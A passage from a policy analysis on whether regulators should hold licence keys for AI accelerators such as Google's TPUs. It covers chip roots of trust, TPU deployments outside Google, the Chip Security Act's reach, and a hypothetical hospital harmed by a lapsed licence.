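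States that shared custody of the keys would detect cheating only if they monitored one another. Aarne and Petrie expect that early agreements would need a register of who owns each chip and random inspections for tampering, and that intelligence agencies would keep searching for secret data centers. Under such an agreement, a government that had refused to let Washington map its computing would have to open its data centers to an international body that included its rivals.

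## How the objections apply to accelerators a cloud company designs for itself

Most of the argument about outside keys assumes that one company makes the chips and another runs them. Google, however, designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), runs most of them in its own data centers and controls the software they boot with. Broadcom co-designs the chips and TSMC manufactures them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. The two other large American cloud companies have similar chips, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia.

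### The control Google already has

In 2017 Google described Titan, a security chip that it puts in its servers and other data-center equipment. Titan sits between a machine's main processor and the memory that holds its startup code, and checks the signature on that code before letting the rest of the machine start. Each Titan has its own identity key. Google records the identities of genuine chips in a registry protected by keys that it keeps offline, and a quorum of its staff must act together before the system certifies a new chip. Google already uses some of the techniques that supporters of shared custody propose, but all the key holders work for Google.

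Two later projects have made such designs public. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, is an open-source root of trust. The chip's maker signs the first piece of replaceable code, and the owner's keys control the code that runs after that. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a root of trust that designers can build into a larger chip such as an accelerator. Its firmware can carry two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the owner. On an Nvidia GPU in a Google data center, Nvidia and Google could each supply one, but on a TPU Google would supply both.

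A regulator could in principle hold one of Caliptra's two keys, which would let it block new firmware. But rationing a chip's use would also require a usage meter and expiring licences. Amazon and Microsoft have their own roots of trust, Nitro and Cerberus, so an outside key would raise much the same questions for them.

Google also tracks the location of its in-house AI chips and others across its data centers for security purposes, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Google did not respond to Reuters, and Reuters does not explain how the tracking works. The claim is easy to believe, because a company that installed a machine and runs its network should know where it is without timing any signals.

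These chips are therefore already under central control, even without a governance key. Google can stop any TPU in its own buildings by cutting the power, disconnecting it or giving it no work. An attacker who took over the systems that manage the fleet might be able to do the same. A licence would let a second party stop the chips when Google wants them to run.

### Which TPUs have left Google's buildings

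Until recently, customers could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Google delivered the first TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). The company did not name the buyers and said it would keep most of its TPUs for its own use or to rent out.

By late October, the TPU business had grown to more than 100 significant customers, according to Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, who said it was supplying TPU systems to customers' data centers and to other providers. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, names Oracle and Crux AI among those providers. Crux AI, a new American cloud company run by a former Google executive, grew out of a joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone, according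 to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026).

Anthropic is the largest known case, and its chips are in more than one kind of facility. ServerNews' *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom* relays an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic would get about a million TPUs, renting 600,000 from Google and buying 400,000 directly from Broadcom. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which used to specialise in cryptocurrency mining, would provide the buildings for the purchased chips, and the neocloud Fluidstack would install and maintain them. In April 2026 Anthropic signed another deal for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, and said the "vast majority" would be in the United States.

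The location of Meta's TPUs is less certain. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* reported in February 2026 that Meta would rent the chips for several years and was considering buying some for its own data centers from 2027. By October, Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, but the article says it is unclear where the chips are.

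Neoclouds are a newer market for Google's TPUs. Chen's *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (July 2026) describes Google's efforts to win over cloud companies that Nvidia supports. DonanımHaber's *Google, yapay zeka çiplerini ilk kez dış müşterilere açıyor*, citing The Information, reports that Google reached an agreement with London-based Fluidstack and held talks with Crusoe and CoreWeave. It adds that Amazon and Microsoft had not yet put their own chips in other cloud companies' data centers.

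In December 2025, Amazon offered to install Trainium and Nvidia chips in customers' buildings and run them itself. In November 2026, クラウド Watch reported in *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) that Google and Amazon were both widening the supply of their chips. Microsoft has distributed Maia less widely. The first two sites it announced for Maia 200, in January 2026, were both in the United States, in Iowa and Arizona.

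### Whether the Chip Security Act covers a company's own foreign sites

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips, and a company can export a chip without selling it. The version that Huizenga offered in June uses a 2018 law's definition of "export", which includes sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. Shipping a chip from one foreign country to another is a re-export. If the final text keeps these definitions, the Act would apply to TPUs that Google sent from Iowa to its own data center in Finland.

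Current TPUs are well above the main threshold for advanced chips in US export rules. The rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Google's Ironwood TPU performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 36,900, while the threshold is 4,800. Whether the rules apply to a TPU shipped directly from the factory in Taiwan to Finland is a separate legal question, because US law covers foreign-made goods only under certain conditions.

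The duty applies when a chip crosses a border or when its user or use changes within a foreign country. It would probably not cover TPUs already running in Google's European data centers until Google moved or sold them. Renting one to a customer in Europe would not in itself be an export of the chip. The Act's enforcement clause would still let the Commerce Department check where exported chips were.

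Google could probably satisfy the Act without giving anyone a key. As an American company, it could attest for its own chips if it certified that it kept continuous and secure control of them, including their repair and disposal. TPUs at Google's own foreign sites fit this condition well. A TPU in a foreign neocloud's building would meet it only if Google kept control of the chip and supervised the repairs. If the neocloud ran the chip, the neocloud would probably need an audit, a location check or the Commerce Department's approval to make its own attestation.

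The November export rule treats American companies' foreign sites similarly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule's licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries has an exception for certain US-related parties, which may cover a cloud company's own data centers there. The rule's worldwide limit on remote computing for Chinese companies starts at a total score of 12 million, or only about 325 Ironwood chips.

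### Three places for the same chip

No vendor could lock Google out of accelerators that Google designed itself. For those in its US data centers, Google therefore has little reason to make Nvidia's complaint that customers would lose faith in a vendor that kept the ability to disable chips. An American regulator holding a licence key would not raise the question of foreign control either, although an international agreement might. If chips in Iowa needed licences signed by China, the US government would have the same objection to foreign control that the Chinese government has now.

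A single refusal is more dangerous here than for most operators, because so many different users depend on one fleet. Google uses TPUs to run its own AI models and rents them to other AI companies, banks and ordinary businesses. If the regulator refused to license Google as a company, all of them could lose service at once. In June 2025, a faulty permission check disrupted Google Cloud around the world, which showed how far a failure can spread through shared systems.

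The regulator could refuse licences for only some chips, but this would be a poor way to stop a particular customer. Suppose a data center has 10,000 TPUs and 8,500 are busy. If licences lapse on 1,000 of them, Google can move the affected work to idle chips without customers noticing. If they lapse on 2,500, only 7,500 chips remain for work that needs 8,500, and Google decides who goes without. To stop one dangerous training run, the regulator would still need Google to identify the chips running it and keep the customer off the others.

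The sovereignty objection becomes stronger when the same chips are in Google's buildings abroad. A customer could take Google to a local court, as the Indian refiner Nayara did with Microsoft, but that court could not make a regulator in Washington sign a licence. With a governance key, a US government could cut off a European customer by letting the chips' licence expire. Without one, it would have to order Google to cut the customer off, and Google could fight the order in court while the chips kept running.

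Google becomes a vendor when its TPUs are installed in another company's data centre. The chips Anthropic bought probably still depend on Google for firmware updates, so Anthropic relies on a company whose AI models compete with its own. Licensing would make the regulator a second outside party that Anthropic depends on. If the regulator licensed each operator separately, it could refuse Google a licence without stopping the 400,000 TPUs that Anthropic reportedly bought. A mistake in a licence circuit common to all the chips could still stop all one million of them.

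Location checks are also most useful in these buildings. Google can guard its own premises, and its chips have not been a large part of reported smuggling. Once it sells TPUs to many companies, it has to rely on those companies and their contractors not to resell them.

| | Google's US sites | Google's sites abroad | Buildings run by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the chips now | Google | Google; the host country can also order it to stop | The operator, the building's owner and possibly Google, through firmware |
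| Security objection to a licence key | Strong: one refusal or outage can reach Google's services and all its customers | Equally strong, and staff abroad depend on a distant authority | Strong, but separate licences for each operator can limit a refusal |
| Sovereignty objection to a US key | None for the United States; foreign customers already depend on US law | Strong: local courts can reach Google but not the regulator | Strongest when a foreign company or government owns the chips |
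| Benefit against smuggling | Small | Small while Google controls the site | Largest |
| June text of the Chip Security Act | Does not apply | Applies to new shipments; Google can probably attest for itself | Applies abroad; the operator may need audits or location checks |

Most of the known TPUs in other companies' buildings appear to be in the United States, so the hardest case, a foreign owner whose chips have a governance key under American control, is still uncommon. It could quickly become common if Google's sales to neoclouds succeed.

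### A hospital whose licence lapses

Suppose a Dutch hospital rents TPUs in Google's region in the Netherlands to help read medical scans. The chips run on eight-day licences from a US regulator and renew them when four days remain. On a Monday, the regulator stops signing new licences because of a dispute with Google over a training run in another country. The first TPUs stop on Friday and the last by the following Tuesday.

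The hospital has broken no rule and may not know that the licence exists. Its doctors have to read more scans themselves, so some patients wait longer. Every other customer in the region has the same problem, and Google loses revenue, but the regulator is hardly affected. If the regulator refused only the Dutch region, Google might be able to move the work to TPUs in another country, but the hospital's contract or privacy obligations might not allow patient data to leave Europe.

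Google is the only party that could easily challenge the refusal, because it holds the licence. However, the June text applies a section of the 2018 export law that exempts decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. If Congress wrote a licensing law the same way, Google could appeal to the agency or the White House and perhaps make a constitutional argument, but it could not bring an ordinary lawsuit claiming that the decision was unreasonable.

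The hospital has a contract with Google but not with the regulator. Cloud contracts usually limit compensation to credits towards future bills and excuse failures that the provider could not prevent. The Dutch government could complain through diplomats, but eight days is very little time for that. European law gives cloud customers a right to switch providers, but this is also too slow, because the notice period can be up to two months and the move is normally allowed another month.

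The best protection for the hospital would be a European authority that could license chips in European regions by itself. Guarding the key better would not help the hospital, and a quorum of American agencies would help only if enough of them disagreed with the refusal. A European authority would do little to weaken Washington's controls on smuggling, because the chips are in a guarded Google building. But Washington could not enforce a limit on AI training in Europe without European agreement, and the power to enforce such a limit may be why it wanted the key.

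If the US government would not share the authority to sign licences, longer licences would be the next best option. If one-year licences were renewed every six months, the hospital would have at least six months to find another supplier, unless its chips lost power and needed a new licence to restart. Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would also help. At 20% of normal capacity, the region could probably run every hospital's scans if Google put them ahead of chatbots and advertising, but the hospital would need that priority in its contract.

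The hospital could also prepare to switch to another company's chips. Tom's Hardware reported that in October 2026 Google announced software that lets programs written in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, run on TPUs mostly without rewriting, a day after Amazon announced something similar for Trainium. A hospital that kept its model in PyTorch could practise running it on another company's chips. This would protect it from a dispute between the regulator and Google, but not from one between the regulator and the Netherlands if every American accelerator needs a licence from that regulator.

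### What external key management shows

Google already sells a service that lets an outside party cut off access to data in its cloud. Customers who don't want Google to hold the keys that protect their files can use Cloud External Key Manager (EKM) and keep those keys with another company. In Germany, for example, the telecommunications group T-Systems offers to hold them. The service works roughly like this:

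1. Google encrypts the customer's data with a data key.
2. It sends the data key to the outside key manager, which encrypts it with a key that never leaves its own system.
3. Google stores the encrypted data beside the encrypted data key.
4. When someone needs the data, Google asks the outside manager to decrypt the data key.
5. The manager agrees or refuses. With an additional feature, Google has to give a reason for each request, and the manager can use it to decide.

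According to its documentation, Google has no control over whether an external key is available and cannot recover the data if the customer loses the key. If the external key manager doesn't respond, the request fails. Google also warns that contacting an outside service over the internet can cause reliability problems and delays, and advises customers who cannot tolerate these to consider keeping their keys with Google.

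Some products have a short grace period. According to its documentation, Bigtable, one of Google's databases, tries to keep working for up to an hour with a copy of the customer's key in memory if it cannot check the key's status. It then starts taking the database offline, and the data become available again once the connection returns. This works like a licence that fails closed, with a margin of one hour instead of Petrie's several days.

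The service is good evidence that a cloud company can operate when an outside party can refuse its requests, and that some customers will accept a higher risk of outages in return for more control. It is also evidence for the security objection, since Google treats the outside connection as a risk to availability even when the customer requested it.

EKM doesn't show that customers would accept a governance key. The customer chooses the EKM partner and can dismiss it, and a failure affects only that customer's data. A government would choose the holder of a governance key, and the key could stop work for everyone on the fleet. EKM protects a customer from its cloud company, whereas a governance key restrains the cloud company and sometimes the customer. The Dutch hospital could keep all its encryption keys in Amsterdam and still lose the chips it uses to read scans if a governance key stopped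 them.

Two features of EKM would improve a licence scheme. Separate keys for each customer keep failures small, and a regulator could partly copy this by using a separate licence key for each region. The duty to state a reason could apply to the regulator too, so that Google could tell its customers why a licence was refused. Neither feature would stop a government from refusing a licence if it was willing to give its reason openly.

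### A company that answers only to itself

Rejecting an outside key leaves a company such as Google to check itself, which is a more serious concern with Google's own TPUs than with Nvidia's chips. A customer who rents an Nvidia GPU from Google gets some evidence about the chip, independent of Google, from Nvidia's certificates. With a TPU, Google designs the chip, owns the data center and signs the statement about the chip's condition, so the customer might be unable to tell a false statement from an honest one.

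Google has commercial reasons to be honest with its tenants. More than 100 companies rent or buy significant numbers of TPUs, and some compete with Google in AI, so evidence that Google had looked at their work would badly hurt its business. These customers can demand independent checks of Google's security. But they have little reason to demand that Google limit its own training runs, which is what some supporters of governance keys want. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2026 that the company's first priority in allocating its chips was having what it needed to compete at the frontier of AI. Google would hold all the keys, even though a rule that slowed that work would put its obligations in direct conflict with its interests.

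The Chip Security Act would do little about this. It does not apply to chips in the United States, and abroad it would probably let Google vouch for itself. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the export-control agency would need about ten more employees to carry out the version that a House committee passed in March (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, cost estimate, 2026). They would have to write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress, leaving little time to inspect Google's data centers. The office also reads the Act as requiring companies that need no export licence to provide information when asked, so the government could obtain Google's records but would have no independent way to check them.

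An outside key would not fully solve the problem either, because Google designs the chip that would check it. If the chips used Petrie's off-switch, Google would be building the circuits meant to restrain it, so it would have the motive and the opportunity to leave a way around them. With Nvidia's chips, Nvidia and the operator would have to collude. A regulator of TPUs would have to inspect the design and then compare finished chips with it, much as rival states would under Aarne and Petrie's proposals. Broadcom and TSMC might notice a secret change, but both earn money from Google and neither has a duty to report one.

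A regulator could instead monitor the chips without having the power to stop them. Google's machines would send signed reports of which chips they contained and what firmware they ran, and an outside auditor would keep a copy that Google could not alter. The auditor could visit sites at random to compare the reports with the racks. If the auditor went offline, no hospital would lose service, and if it had a complaint, all it could do is publish it. This answers most of both objections in all three placements. It would not stop a dangerous training run, and it would detect determined cheating only if the inspectors could find chips that Google had left out of the reports.

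### What the companies have said

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have made public statements on related subjects, but these don't settle the companies' position on outside control of governance keys. All three belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. Mike Flynn of the council objected to mandatory chip tracking, and his argument about trust would apply more strongly to a licence key, but it does not commit them to a position on one.

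If accelerators needed a new licence from Washington every week, the assurances that Amazon and Microsoft have given about their European clouds would be weaker. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It says the service can keep running if it is cut off from the rest of the world, and that its staff in Europe would have independent access to a copy of the source code. Without new licences, neither the staff nor the source code could keep the accelerators running. Microsoft has promised to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services, but its chips could stop for lack of a licence even if it won in court.
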